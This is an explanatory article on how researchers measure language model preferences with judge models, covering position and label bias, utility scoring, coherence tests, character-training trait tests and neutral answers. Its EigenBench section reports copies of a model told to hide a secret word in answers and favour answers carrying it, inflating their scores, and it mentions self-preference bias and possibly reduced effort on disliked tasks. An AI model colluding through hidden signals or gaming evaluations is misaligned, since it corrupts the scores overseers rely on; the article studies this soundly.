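# Measuring language model preferences with model-based judges and their biases

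## What is measured when a language model judges preferences

Measuring a language model's preferences means giving the model choices and turning its answers into numbers that describe what it tends to pick, such as one task or outcome over another. A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developers train it on enormous amounts of text and then adjust it in further rounds, but they never write down a full list of its preferences, so researchers have to infer them from its outputs. Because there may be tens of thousands of outputs, researchers often use a second language model to read or compare them, and that model has its own biases.

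The word "preference" implies less here than in ordinary speech. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, use it for a stable disposition to choose certain kinds of task, and they take no position on whether a model has any experience of choosing. The *subject model* is the model whose preferences are being measured. The *judge model* is the model that chooses, scores or classifies during the measurement. When one model fills both roles, the measurement is *self-judging*.

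Researchers and developers measure model preferences for several reasons. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that the risk from an AI system depends on its goals and values as well as its abilities, so its values are worth auditing. Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that a household that lets a model pick its investments also gets the model's attitude to risk, which may not suit the household. Developers can use the same methods to check their training. In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked Claude Mythos 5 for its views on its constitution, the document that sets out the company's intended values for it, and a judge model scored the answers 8.0 out of 10 for endorsement. Anthropic also measures task preferences as part of a welfare assessment. Most of what Claude does is assigned work,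 so these preferences may indicate whether that work satisfies or frustrates it, if it has any welfare to assess.

### Stated and revealed preferences

A model's *stated preference* is what it says it prefers when asked directly, and its *revealed preference* is what its choices in a concrete situation imply. The two differ systematically in people, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to match more closely in a language model.

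Researchers disagree about what separates stated preferences from revealed ones. Mazeika and colleagues show a model two short descriptions of the world, ask which it would prefer, and class the answers mainly as stated preferences. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, treat a model's decisions in detailed moral dilemmas as revealed preferences. Buchanan and Foster also use "revealed" for a single-letter answer, A or B, to a question about two imaginary portfolios. Wang and colleagues hold that a choice reveals a preference only if the model then faces the consequences, which rules out hypothetical dilemmas, however detailed. They therefore required their 20 subject models to carry out the tasks they chose. For example, a model offered a list of 20 temperature conversions and a list of 40 had to choose one and then do the conversions.

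The stricter usage of "revealed preference" seems better, though even then the model may have little at stake. Wang and colleagues use the number of tokens a model writes as a stand-in for effort, but nobody knows whether writing a longer list is a burden to it. When a paper in this literature uses the phrase, it helps to check what the model actually had to do.

### Four jobs called judging

Papers use the word "judge" for at least four different tasks, and an error in one does not necessarily imply an error in another.

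In the simplest design, the prompt offers two outcomes or tasks and the subject model chooses one. Anthropic ran a 50-round tournament of such choices over 3,600 tasks. Harmful requests such as covert sabotage ranked at the bottom, and creative world-building was among the tasks at the top. Because the subject makes every choice, self-judging is unavoidable, but there is no outside judge to misinterpret a free-form reply. The distortions come from the question, since the order of the options, the letters that label them and the wording around them can all affect the choice. If the prompt allows no neutral option, indifference also looks like a preference.

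A judge model's second job is to sort answers that the subject gives in its own words into categories such as "prefers A", "prefers B" or "neutral". Mahajan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sort the replies of 24 subject models into four types, with separate categories for "equal preference" and "depends". Suppose a subject writes that it would happily do either task, though the poem sounds fun. One judge may label this a preference for the poem and another may label it neutral, even though the subject's preference hasn't changed. Padolsey, in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, an essay for the Collective Intelligence Project, reports that when he changed the prompt template or just the order of the categories, models reclassified the same ambiguous item nearly every time. One advantage of sorting is that a person can read the same reply and check the label.

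*The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) points out that when a judge infers a model's self-image from its conversations, the result is the judge's reading after the fact, whereas asking the model which of two attributes it would rather have yields the model's own preference.

Judges also compare two finished answers, without knowing how each was produced, and say which is better. This measures quality, which is evidence about preferences only if a model's preferences affect how well it works. Wang and colleagues mention the possibility that models work less hard on tasks they disprefer. If so, the work should be worse, and a judge who does not know which task the model liked could detect the difference. The judge's own tastes also affect the result. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a statistical model of judges' verdicts, gives each judge separate terms for an answer's position, its length,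 and whether it comes from the judge's own model family. Hiding an answer's source does not hide its style, so a blind judge may still favor answers from its own family.

Finally, a subject may grade text that could be its own. All the distortions of blind comparison then apply, along with self-preference bias, which is a judge's favour for its own output beyond what quality explains. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-analysed experiments in which models chose between texts, and found that order alone decided a median of 40% of the items in a run. In the runs that allowed the comparison, that share was about the same whether or not the selecting model had written one of the texts. An order effect that large can make a single lopsided result look like self-preference.

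Data on a model's preferences have to come from that model, though other models can read or grade its answers. If a researcher asks GPT-4o-mini whether Claude would rather write a poem or convert temperatures, the reply is a guess about Claude. The guess may be good, but it may also reflect what GPT-4o-mini itself would pick.

### One measurement, from prompt to number

A prompt might offer a subject model two numbered tasks: writing a short poem about a harbour, and converting 40 temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The model must write the number of its choice on the first line and then do that task. *Social Priors* (2026) uses a prompt of this kind, with letters instead of numbers, and reads the choice from the probability that the model assigns to each label as its first token. Where a company does not expose those probabilities, researchers can repeat the question and count the choices.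 Mazeika and colleagues usually ask each question ten times.

Suppose a researcher runs the prompt 100 times with the poem in slot 1, and the model chooses the poem 90 times. The researcher then runs it another 100 times with the temperatures in slot 1, and the model chooses the poem only 60 times. Stopping after the first 100 runs would have led the researcher to report too strong a preference for poetry.

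| Order of the tasks | Model chooses A | Odds for A | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A listed first | 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| A listed second | 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
| Average of the percentages | 75% | | |
| Average of the log-odds | about 79% | about 3.7 to 1 | 1.30 |

The tasks are the same in both batches, so the 30-point gap comes from the order. This is *position bias*, a judge's tendency to pick an option because of where it appears. Listing A first favors A, and listing it second favors B. Running both orders equally often makes the two effects counteract each other, and the average is 150 choices out of 200, or 75%.

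That figure is serviceable, but it is probably a little low. Percentages bunch up towards the ends of their scale: a push that would carry a model from 50% to 71% cannot carry it from 90% to 111%. Statisticians therefore often work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, which have no ceiling. Write *p* for the model's lean towards A and *b* for the push that the first slot gives. Then

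*p* + *b* = ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20 when A comes first, and

*p* − *b* = ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41 when A comes second.

Adding the two lines and halving gives *p* = 1.30, which converts back to about 79%, the rate at which the model would choose the poem if position had no effect. Subtracting them and halving gives *b* = 0.90, which means the model would choose the first of two tasks it liked equally about 71% of the time. This position effect adds 11 points to the 79% when the poem comes first and subtracts 19 when it comes second, so the plain average of the two rates is below 79%.

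Liu and colleagues calculated the size of this shortfall. Averaging the percentages gives 50% for an indifferent judge, as it should, but it also pulls every other preference towards 50%. Near the point of indifference, it multiplies the strength of a preference, in log-odds, by about 1 − *D*², where *D* is how much more often the judge picks the first of two equally good options than the second. In the poem example, *D* is 0.42 and the factor is 0.82, so the loss is mild. For a judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time, *D* is 0.8 and the factor is about 0.36.

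All of this assumes that position bias is equally strong for every pair. Mazeika and colleagues interpret it differently. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to choose between $3,000 and a car, and it answered "A" whichever option had that label. When the amount was $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when it was $1,000, it chose the car in both. They conclude that "always pick A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to name one option. If this also holds for the poem comparison, the model prefers the poem in 60% of runs, prefers the temperatures in 10%, and is indifferent in the remaining 30%, where it picks whichever comes first. Splitting the indifferent runs evenly gives exactly 75% for the poem.

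So the choice between 75% and 79% depends on a theory of where position bias comes from. The car example does not show which theory is right, because a constant push would also decide close calls and be outweighed by strong preferences. Mazeika and colleagues add that their utility models, which assign each outcome a number from many such choices, predict held-out choices better when they pool both orders, but that would happen under either theory. The plain average also has a practical advantage, because the log-odds of 100% are infinite and small samples often produce 100%. Publishing both raw rates is safest.

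Real gaps can be much wider than the one in the example. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) describes a model that, with step-by-step reasoning turned off, chose the stereotypical sentence in a pair 35% of the time when it came first and 94% when it came second. Taken alone, the two orders would have supported confident but opposite conclusions. With reasoning turned on, the model's position bias reversed, so a correction worked out for one setting cannot simply be reused in the other.

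A judge may favour an option because of its label letter rather than its position. *Your LLM Judge may be biased* describes a test in which Llama 2, an early open model from Meta, sorted film reviews into "(A) Negative" and "(B) Positive". It got every positive review right but only 15% of the negative ones. The experimenters ruled out a preference for positive answers by swapping the labels, then ruled out a preference for the last option by swapping the lines. The model favoured "(B)". With the letters P and N, it got 75% of the positive reviews and 96% of the negative ones right. Swapping the tasks while the letters stay in place, as in the poem example, cancels both letter bias and position bias but can't distinguish them. That requires varying the letters separately from the order, so *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) chooses its label letters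 at random and uses both orders equally often. Asking the judge to be fair is a poor substitute. In one of Padolsey's tests, an instruction to avoid position bias increased the models' lean towards the second option by more than five percentage points.

### Confounds

A *confound* is something that varies along with the thing under study and could produce the same result by itself. Position is a manageable confound because it has only two settings here, and a researcher can run both. The wording of the question, the training of the model, and the identity of the judge are also confounds, and they are much harder to manage.

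Wording has no natural opposite to swap it with, because there are endless ways to ask which task a model would rather do and none of them is neutral. How much this matters varies. Mazeika and colleagues rephrased their question in several ways and found that the preference rankings of GPT-4o and its smaller version barely moved. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio, worse than the other two on both risk and return, and found that this could change how strongly a model favoured one of the original two. The order of preference was mostly stable but its strength was not, which is a reason not to read much into the exact size of a number like 79%.

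A measured preference may also reflect what a developer rewarded in training. *Fine-tuning* is further training that adjusts a finished model's internal numbers, its weights, towards a chosen objective. Buchanan and Foster used it to give an open model preset levels of risk tolerance, and its choices then matched the targets closely. Anthropic concedes that everything it measures arises from training in some form, but does not regard this as strong evidence against the preferences being authentic. It gives more weight to the place they have in the model's psychology now. That is a reasonable answer to a question about welfare, but it does not help someone who wants to know what a round of fine-tuning changed. When one model is both subject and judge, the same round may alter both what it favours and how it judges, and a comparison of before and after cannot separate the two.

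When a second model judges the answers, the result depends on which model is used. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) held the answers fixed and changed only the judge. Replacing a Qwen3 model of 1.7 billion parameters with the 4-billion-parameter version raised the share of correct verdicts on LLMBar, a deliberately tricky set of paired answers, from 46% to 62%. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that if a judge is biased, collecting more of its verdicts only narrows the margin of error around the wrong number.

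## From pairwise choices to preference scores

A choice rate such as the 75% for the poem describes one pair of tasks. A study with 500 options has 124,750 pairs, too many for most researchers to test and far too many for anyone to read. Researchers therefore give each option a single number, its *utility score*, and set the scores so that the differences between them predict the choices.

### Three formulas for one choice

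The psychologist Louis Thurstone published the oldest standard method in 1927. It assumes that the value a chooser puts on an option varies a little from one occasion to the next. Each time, option *i* gets a value drawn from a bell curve with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and the chooser takes the option whose value happens to be higher. If the draws are independent, the difference between two of them also follows a bell curve, and so

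P(*i* chosen over *j*) = Φ( (μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²) ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. The poem's 75% corresponds to *z* = 0.674. If both tasks have a standard deviation of 1, the root is √2, or 1.414, and the gap between the two means is 0.674 × 1.414 = 0.95.

The Bradley–Terry model of 1952 gives every option a score *s* without using bell curves. The log-odds of choosing *i* over *j* are *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ. If the poem is chosen 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and its score is higher by ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Elo ratings, used in chess, follow the same curve in larger units, with every 400 points multiplying the odds by ten. On this scale, the poem leads by 400 × log₁₀ 3 ≈ 191 points.

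| Choice rate | Thurstone gap (standard deviations of 1) | Bradley–Terry gap (log-odds) | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.95 | 1.10 | 191 |
| 90% | 1.81 | 2.20 | 382 |
| 99% | 3.29 | 4.60 | 798 |

The choice of formula matters little for most purposes. All of them are useful because they predict choices that researchers haven't tested yet. Suppose the model also prefers the temperatures to sorting a list of postcodes 75% of the time. Bradley–Terry multiplies the odds, 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, and predicts that the model will choose the poem over the postcodes 90% of the time. Thurstone's formula with equal variances predicts 91%. If the real rate were 50%, neither formula could fit all three pairs, which would cast doubt on the idea that the model's preferences lie on a single scale.

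Thurstone's version is more flexible because each option can have its own standard deviation. If the poem's standard deviation were 3 instead of 1, the same gap of 0.95 would give a choice rate of only 62%.

None of these scales has a natural zero, since adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) sets the average score to zero. A negative score then means that an option scored below the average of its list, not necessarily that the model dislikes it. An option's score can fall below zero just because the researcher added options the model prefers.

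### Utility Engineering and its tests of coherence

Mazeika and colleagues used Thurstone's model in February 2025 to produce the best-known result in this field. They wrote 500 outcomes as short sentences, such as the gift of a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and a devastating asteroid impact, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. They concluded that language models have coherent value systems and that the coherence grows with scale. They mainly measured scale by the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, so the claim is about ability at least as much as size.

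The first round compared each outcome with the same number of randomly chosen others, and a fit to the answers gave rough scores. The procedure then repeatedly picked pairs of outcomes that had similar scores and few comparisons so far, asked about those pairs, and fitted the scores again. Pairs with similar scores are the most informative because the model's choice is hard to predict, whereas asking ten times whether it would rather have a kayak or an asteroid impact would mostly waste money.

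The word "coherent" covers two conditions from decision theory. *Completeness* means that for any two outcomes, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues approximated it by measuring how decisively a model chose and how consistent its choices were across variations of the same comparison, and larger models did better. This is a loose proxy, because an indifferent model also satisfies the definition. *Transitivity* means that a model preferring *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* also prefers *x* to *z*. When the researchers sampled sets of three outcomes, the largest models' preferences formed a cycle in under 1% of them, compared with the 25% expected from random choices.

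They also fitted the scores on some pairs and checked whether the higher-scoring outcome won in others. Accuracy on these held-out pairs rose with scale too. Linear predictors trained on the models' internal activations also recovered the preferences better in larger models. That suggests the ranking, or something closely correlated with it, exists inside the model before it writes "A" or "B".

The method has since worked on newer models. Autenrieth (2026) wrote 144 teaching scenarios for *How AI Systems Think About Education* and asked GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, to choose between the scenarios in all 10,296 pairs, ten times each. The model's preferences were free of cycles in 99.78% of the sampled sets of three scenarios, and the fitted scores matched 92.79% of its preferences.

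These figures are impressive, but the scenarios made them easier to reach. Each of 48 educational principles appears in a version that follows it, a neutral version and a version that contradicts it. Suppose a model could only sort the scenarios into those three groups and chose at random within each group. A cycle would require three scenarios from the same group, which happens in about 11% of sets of three, and random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of those. This model would be 97.3% transitive, and its scores would match about 84% of its choices. GPT-5.1 exceeds both figures, so its preferences are finer than the three groups. Still, its 99.78% transitivity is more fairly compared with this model's 97% than with the 75% expected from entirely random choices.

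The 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* also include very good and very bad ones, and weaker models may sometimes fail to tell them apart. Better reading comprehension could therefore explain some of the increase in coherence with scale.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* repeats the fitting on 136 to 168 outcomes per topic, presenting each pair in both orders and holding out 5% of pairs. It counts a reply that picks neither option as half a vote for each, so refusing to compare two groups of lives produces the same score as judging them equally valuable.

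### Are the scores values?

A model can produce coherent preference scores that don't reflect its own values. Mazeika and colleagues also had a Llama model answer the questions while playing various American politicians. The scores for Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 with those for Donald Trump. Llama can't plausibly hold all of these politicians' values, so the scores describe whatever character the prompt calls up. The default assistant's preferences still matter for safety, whoever they belong to, because it is the character most people deal with. But measuring them only supports a claim about the model's values under its usual prompt.

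The most quoted results, exchange rates between lives, need particular care. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b* to the utility of *N* lives, then calculated how many lives from one country matched the utility of a given number from another. By this method, one Japanese life had roughly the same utility for GPT-4o as ten American lives. *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, by Arctotherium, applies a similar method to newer models. The introduction to a repost of it puts the original gap between Nigerians and Americans at about 20 to 1.

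Suppose two countries have the same slope *a* = 0.5, and their intercepts *b* differ by 1.15. The exchange rate is e^(1.15/0.5), or about 10 to 1. With equal numbers of lives on each side and standard deviations of 1, a utility gap of 1.15 means that the model picks the favoured country 79% of the time. If the slope were 1, the same 79% would give an exchange rate of about 3 to 1. A model whose choices depend little on the number of lives has a low slope, so this insensitivity can be mistaken for extreme prejudice. A 79% preference for one nationality over another is still worth knowing about, but the 10 to 1 exchange rate depends heavily on the curve.

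Whether the scores carry over from one setting to another is disputed. The preference rankings of GPT-4o and its smaller version held when the questions were translated into six other languages and when long software-engineering logs preceded them. Critics doubted that a model has a single utility function that holds across differently worded experiments. Mazeika replied online that some of those rewordings describe different states of the world, so the scores should differ. But Mazeika agreed that the models contain no single utility function, and reported that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one. That is a large concession about the exchange rates, because current models often reason before they answer.

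The preference scores give only a stable ordering of quick answers under a standard prompt. Showing that a model has "values" in a stronger sense, such as something that guides what it does, requires evidence from its behaviour.

### When a judge has to name the choice

In all of these studies the subject model states its own choice. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) instead used a judge model, GLM 4.5 Air, to infer the choice. They offered the subject two one-word traits from a list of 144, such as *poetic* and *methodical*, and told it to adopt one for the whole conversation without revealing which. The subject then answered an ordinary user's message, and the judge read the answer and named the trait. Maiya and colleagues converted 25,000 of these verdicts into Elo scores, using about 350 comparisons per trait.

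One version of the prompt asked the subject which trait it would most like to adopt, another asked which felt most like itself, and a third told it to choose at random. The random version is a useful control because a lean that persists under that instruction looks more like a default tendency than a preference.

Maiya and colleagues wanted to measure *character training*, further training meant to give an assistant a particular personality. They wrote a short constitution of about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas. They had GLM 4.5 Air answer prompts in character, and trained three small open models to favour its answers over their own. They then trained each model on its descriptions of itself and its conversations with itself.

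Before training, the three models ranked the traits differently. Qwen 2.5 leaned towards methodical and formal, Llama 3.1 towards colloquial, and Gemma 3 towards excitable and even anxious. The average rank correlation between them was 0.44, where 1 means an identical order. After training on the constitution for a loving assistant, the correlation rose to 0.87 and the traits' scores spread much further apart. Training also pushed down the opposites of the desired traits, although the constitutions focused on what the assistant should be.

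GLM 4.5 Air supplied the examples of loving answers used to train the models, and it later judged which answers sounded loving. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that this may introduce "bias and circularity" and recommend human raters and a second judge.

A judge that misreads the subject's choices can shrink the measured gap between traits. Suppose the subject picks *methodical* over *poetic* 90% of the time, and the judge mistakes each for the other 20% of the time. The judge then reports *methodical* in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases, which reduces the gap from 382 Elo points to 182. At this error rate, no trait can win more than 80% of its comparisons, so no measured gap between two traits can exceed 241 points, however strong the preference.

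Random errors of this sort shrink the differences between scores but keep the scores in order. Uneven errors can make an indifferent subject appear to have a preference. For example, if the subject chooses methodical and poetic answers equally often, and the judge recognises every methodical answer but mistakes 30% of the poetic ones for methodical, the judge reports *methodical* 65% of the time and the subject appears to favour it by 108 points.

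The judge's error rate also affects the before-and-after comparison. Suppose the subject that picks *methodical* 90% of the time makes the same choices after training, but its style becomes easier to recognise, so the judge's error rate falls from 20% to 5%. The measured gap grows from 182 points to 315. Some of the apparent strengthening of preferences could therefore come from the subject expressing traits more recognisably. It would be hard to explain the whole result that way, particularly the suppression of opposing traits, but the published scores do not show how much this effect contributes. A researcher could measure it by telling the subject which trait to adopt and counting how often the judge identifies it correctly.

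*Same Voice, Different Lab* (Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo, 2026) applied the trait test to nine models from nine developers, about 10,000 times each, again with GLM 4.5 Air as the judge. The models' rankings were similar, with a mean rank correlation of 0.763 and a range of 0.636 to 0.906 across pairs of models. For every model, traits such as *systematic* and *analytical* ranked near the top, and *foolish* and *sycophantic* were in the bottom 15. The models differed most on mid-ranked traits such as *poetic* and *playful*. The paper also compared GPT-4o with its successor GPT-5.1 and found that *poetic* fell from 29th place to 124th, while *patient* rose from 79th to 17th.

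That last comparison fits what users said about the two models, which is some evidence that the method picks up real differences. The overall similarity is harder to interpret. If someone asks for help with a spreadsheet, almost any competent answer looks systematic, whichever trait the model chose. A judge that defaults to *systematic* in unclear cases will do so for all nine models and make them look more alike. Krishna and colleagues left out models from the GLM family to avoid self-preference bias, and they acknowledge that their conclusions depend on one judge.

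### Letting the models judge one another

One response to that dependence is to use many judges. In *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025), a group of models answer the same scenarios and judge one another's answers against a written constitution, such as one for "universal kindness". The models do not see the constitution while answering, and the judges are not told which model wrote each answer. A judge writes a reflection on each of two answers, then picks the better one or declares a tie. If its pick changes when the order of the answers is swapped, the pair counts as a tie.

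Chang and colleagues fit a version of Bradley–Terry that allows for ties and lets each judge interpret the constitution in its own way. From this they calculate *T*ᵢⱼ, roughly the chance that judge *i* would pick model *j*'s answer as the best of the whole group. The final scores *t* satisfy

*t*ⱼ = Σᵢ *t*ᵢ *T*ᵢⱼ,

so each judge's opinion counts in proportion to that judge's own score. This sounds circular, but the equation has exactly one solution once the scores have to add up to 1. Take two models. A gives 70% of its trust to itself and 30% to B, while B gives 60% to A and 40% to itself. A plain average of the two judges gives A 65%. The weighted version gives it 66.7%, because A has more say and thinks more highly of A. Chang and colleagues then convert the scores to an Elo-like scale as 1500 + 400 log₁₀(*N* *t*ⱼ), where *N* is the number of models.

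The weighting is based on the premise that models that follow the constitution better are also better at judging whether others do. In slides on the method, Chang and colleagues call it a key insight that kinder models are better judges of kindness, but they concede in their paper that plainspoken models may be no better at judging plainspokenness.

The most striking evidence for the method comes from GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. Fifteen models judged one another's answers without seeing the correct ones, and the resulting ranking was only 12 swaps of neighbours away from the true ranking by accuracy, out of a possible 105. This shows that pooled judgements can recover a real ability, but it is much weaker evidence for the premise. The judges' weights ran from 0.048 to 0.076, when equal weights would be 0.067, so the most trusted judge counted only about 1.6 times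 as much as the least trusted. A plain average would probably have done nearly as well. GPQA is also a favourable case, since a model that knows the right answer can usually recognise it in another model's work. The same may not be true of kindness, because someone can judge it shrewdly without being very kind.

Chang and colleagues also asked seven people, some of them from the research team, to judge kindness. They report that the average distance between two people's trust scores, 0.3133, was almost the same as between a person and a model, 0.3130. But their human average includes each person's distance from themselves, which is zero. Excluding those zeros raises the average to about 0.37, so on this measure people agreed with the models slightly more than with one another. This is encouraging for model judges, though each person supplied only about 400 judgements, and noise in those would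 increase the measured distance between people. The comparison also leaves the premise untested. A direct test would check whether the models that score highest for kindness also give the verdicts closest to the human ones.

Another experiment suggests the opposite. Chang and colleagues told some copies of a model to slip a secret word into their answers and to favour any answer containing it. As they added more of these copies, the copies' scores and their weight as judges rose rapidly, though the word had nothing to do with kindness. The scores of the honest models relative to one another hardly changed. Models from the same family could do something similar without being told to, since a shared style could serve as the secret word.

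EigenBench provides another check on character training. A Llama model trained on the loving constitution scored 1573, up from 1426 for the original. The original model scored 1579 with the same constitution in its prompt, so the test detected the loving behaviour but did not distinguish training from prompting. The trained and prompted models were both among the six judges.

### Why accurate prediction does not rule out bias

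A judge that always picks the longer of two descriptions makes choices that contain no cycles. If the descriptions all differ in length, scores based on length will predict every held-out pair correctly. The judge therefore passes the tests of coherence perfectly, even though its scores measure the number of words.

The general case takes one line. Let *p*ᵢ be how much a model prefers option *i*, and *b*ᵢ the extra pull of some feature that should not count, such as length or a cheerful tone. In Bradley–Terry form, the log-odds of choosing *i* over *j* are

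(*p*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ) − (*p*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ).

The fitted score for each option is therefore *p*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ, and no number of comparisons between the same options can separate the preference from the bias. Held-out pairs contain the same bias as the pairs used for fitting, so a stable bias is as easy to predict as a stable preference. Position bias depends on where an option appears rather than on the option itself, so swapping the order exposes it.

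Making a judge more consistent doesn't solve this either. When Chang and colleagues had judges reflect on each answer before comparing, the share of cycles in GPT-4.1 Nano's choices fell from 15% to 5%. The drop could mean that this small OpenAI model became a better judge, or that it applied the same mistaken standard more reliably.

To separate *p* from *b*, a researcher has to either change the suspect feature without changing the option, or use options whose correct order is already known. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* includes a check of the second kind, which tests whether saving more lives scores higher than saving fewer within a single country, religion or species. A model that ignores the number of lives would fail, but one that adds the same bonus to every outcome involving one country would pass, because the bonus doesn't change the order within that country.

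## Neutral options and neutral baselines

Researchers use the word "neutral" for four different things, and each guards against a different error.

| What is neutral | Example | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| An answer | The model may reply "equal" or "it depends" | A forced choice makes indifference look like a preference |
| A task or outcome | "Do nothing" competes with the poem and the temperatures | The scale has no natural zero |
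| A wording | A bland sentence takes the place of an alarming one | Any added text may change the answer, whatever it means |
| A pair | The judge compares a poem with an identical copy | The judge may report a preference when there is nothing to prefer |

A study can have one of these without the others. For example, it can let models answer "equal" but not establish whether they like any of the tasks.

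### Allowing a neutral answer

Mahajan and colleagues directly tested how much a neutral option matters. They varied the answers a model could give and examined whether it prioritized the same values in its decisions as in the abstract. Their 16 values, which include privacy, truthfulness and care, come from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI have published.

To measure stated preferences, they asked 24 models which of two values should generally take priority when they conflict. Each model was asked about all 240 ordered pairs of the 16 values in five wordings, for a total of 1,200 questions. To measure revealed preferences, in their looser sense of the term, they used 3,000 dilemmas with two possible actions each. In one dilemma, the model is an AI system monitoring a clinical trial. When a model chose an action, they counted a win for the values behind it and a loss for the values behind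 the other action, then ranked the values by Elo rating.

Both parts had a forced version, with only two answers, and an expanded version that added "equal" and "depends / cannot decide". Mahajan and colleagues left all neutral answers out of the rankings, then compared the stated and revealed rankings.

| Stated questions | Dilemmas | Rank correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Very different from model to model; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
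| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Markedly higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The models often gave neutral answers. On the stated questions, the share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% for the most decisive model to 100% for the least decisive. In the dilemmas, Mistral's 8-billion-parameter models gave neutral answers almost every time.

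Dropping neutral answers can raise a correlation by removing choices that carry little information. Suppose a model compares privacy with other values ten times. It has a real view in four comparisons and favours privacy in three of them. It has no view in the other six, but a forced question still makes it choose, and some quirk of the wording leads it to pick privacy only once. Privacy's forced win rate is 4 out of 10, or 40%. If the model can give neutral answers and the researcher drops them, the win rate is 3 out of 4, or 75%. If the model's real views also drive its decisions in the dilemmas, the 75% will match those decisions better.

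Random noise in a ranking multiplies its correlation with anything else by about √*r*, where *r* is the share of the ranking's variation that is not noise. If noise alone explained the jump from 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B, *r* for the forced ranking would be at most about (0.2 / 0.7)², or 0.08, so at least 92% of its variation would be noise. That much noise is hard to reconcile with the orderly forced choices in *Utility Engineering*, though abstract values may be harder to compare than kayaks and asteroids. A rank correlation over only 16 values is also imprecise. Still, it seems likely that dropping answers did more than remove noise.

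The neutral option may have changed which values privacy was compared with. In the forced version, every value is compared with every other value equally often, so the win rates are comparable. Once the neutral answers are removed, privacy may be left mostly with comparisons against values that the model ranks low, which would be enough to raise its win rate. Removing neutral answers also leaves less data. Each value appears in 150 of the 1,200 questions, so a model that is neutral 90% of the time leaves about 15 usable answers per value, and one that is neutral 99% of the time leaves one or two. Mahajan and colleagues excluded models above 99%, but rankings for models just below that limit are based on very few answers.

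The correlation of 0.7 therefore applies only to the minority of comparisons in which the model expressed a preference. The sharp drop in correlation in the last row of the table is also based on few choices. It may mean, as Mahajan and colleagues interpret it, that models have few firm priorities in concrete situations, but a ranking built from so few choices would correlate poorly with any other ranking.

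The answer format also affected whether more capable models had more consistent rankings. When neutral answers were allowed only in the stated questions, the correlation between capability and consistency was 0.58 across 16 models. In the other two combinations, it was −0.2 and −0.04.

Mahajan and colleagues then put each model's stated ranking into its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, and told it to follow that ranking when deciding the dilemmas. The match between stated and revealed rankings often got worse, and consistently so for the Claude models. This suggests that most models could not simply apply even the filtered ranking.

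### What a neutral answer means

"Equal" and "depends" are different answers, though Mahajan and colleagues count both as neutral. "Equal" means that the two values matter to the same degree, while "depends" means that the question lacks the detail needed to answer it. "Depends" is arguably correct when the question is whether privacy should generally outrank security. It is harder to defend in a dilemma that supplies the details, where it may reflect training that discourages models from taking sides.

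The label may also be wrong. GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies, and a reply that picks an action and then hedges for a paragraph could be labelled either way. Mislabelling changes both the neutrality rate and the ranking, because the ranking excludes replies labelled neutral. In the expanded dilemmas, the models had to state a letter at the start of their response, so GPT-4o-mini's labels could easily be checked against those letters.

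A judge may give two answers the same score because it uses too few distinct scores, even though it can often tell which answer is better. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 graded answers one at a time from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs tied. GPT-5 then directly compared the answers in 3,662 tied pairs where one answer was better by a reference standard. Ties were still allowed, but it picked a winner 97.9% of the time, with an accuracy of 78.5%.

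Researchers also disagree about how to handle neutral answers. Suppose a model chooses the poem 30 times, the temperatures 10 times and "equal" 60 times. Dropping the neutral answers gives the poem 75%, while counting each as half a vote for both tasks gives it 60%. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) picks a winner at random when a judge's verdicts in the two orders disagree, which has the same average effect as half a vote but adds noise. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* drops ties from a regression on the quality of the models' work, although ties made up 4,535 of the 8,400 judged pairs. Each choice is defensible, but a paper should publish all three counts because the same answers can give either 75% or 60%.

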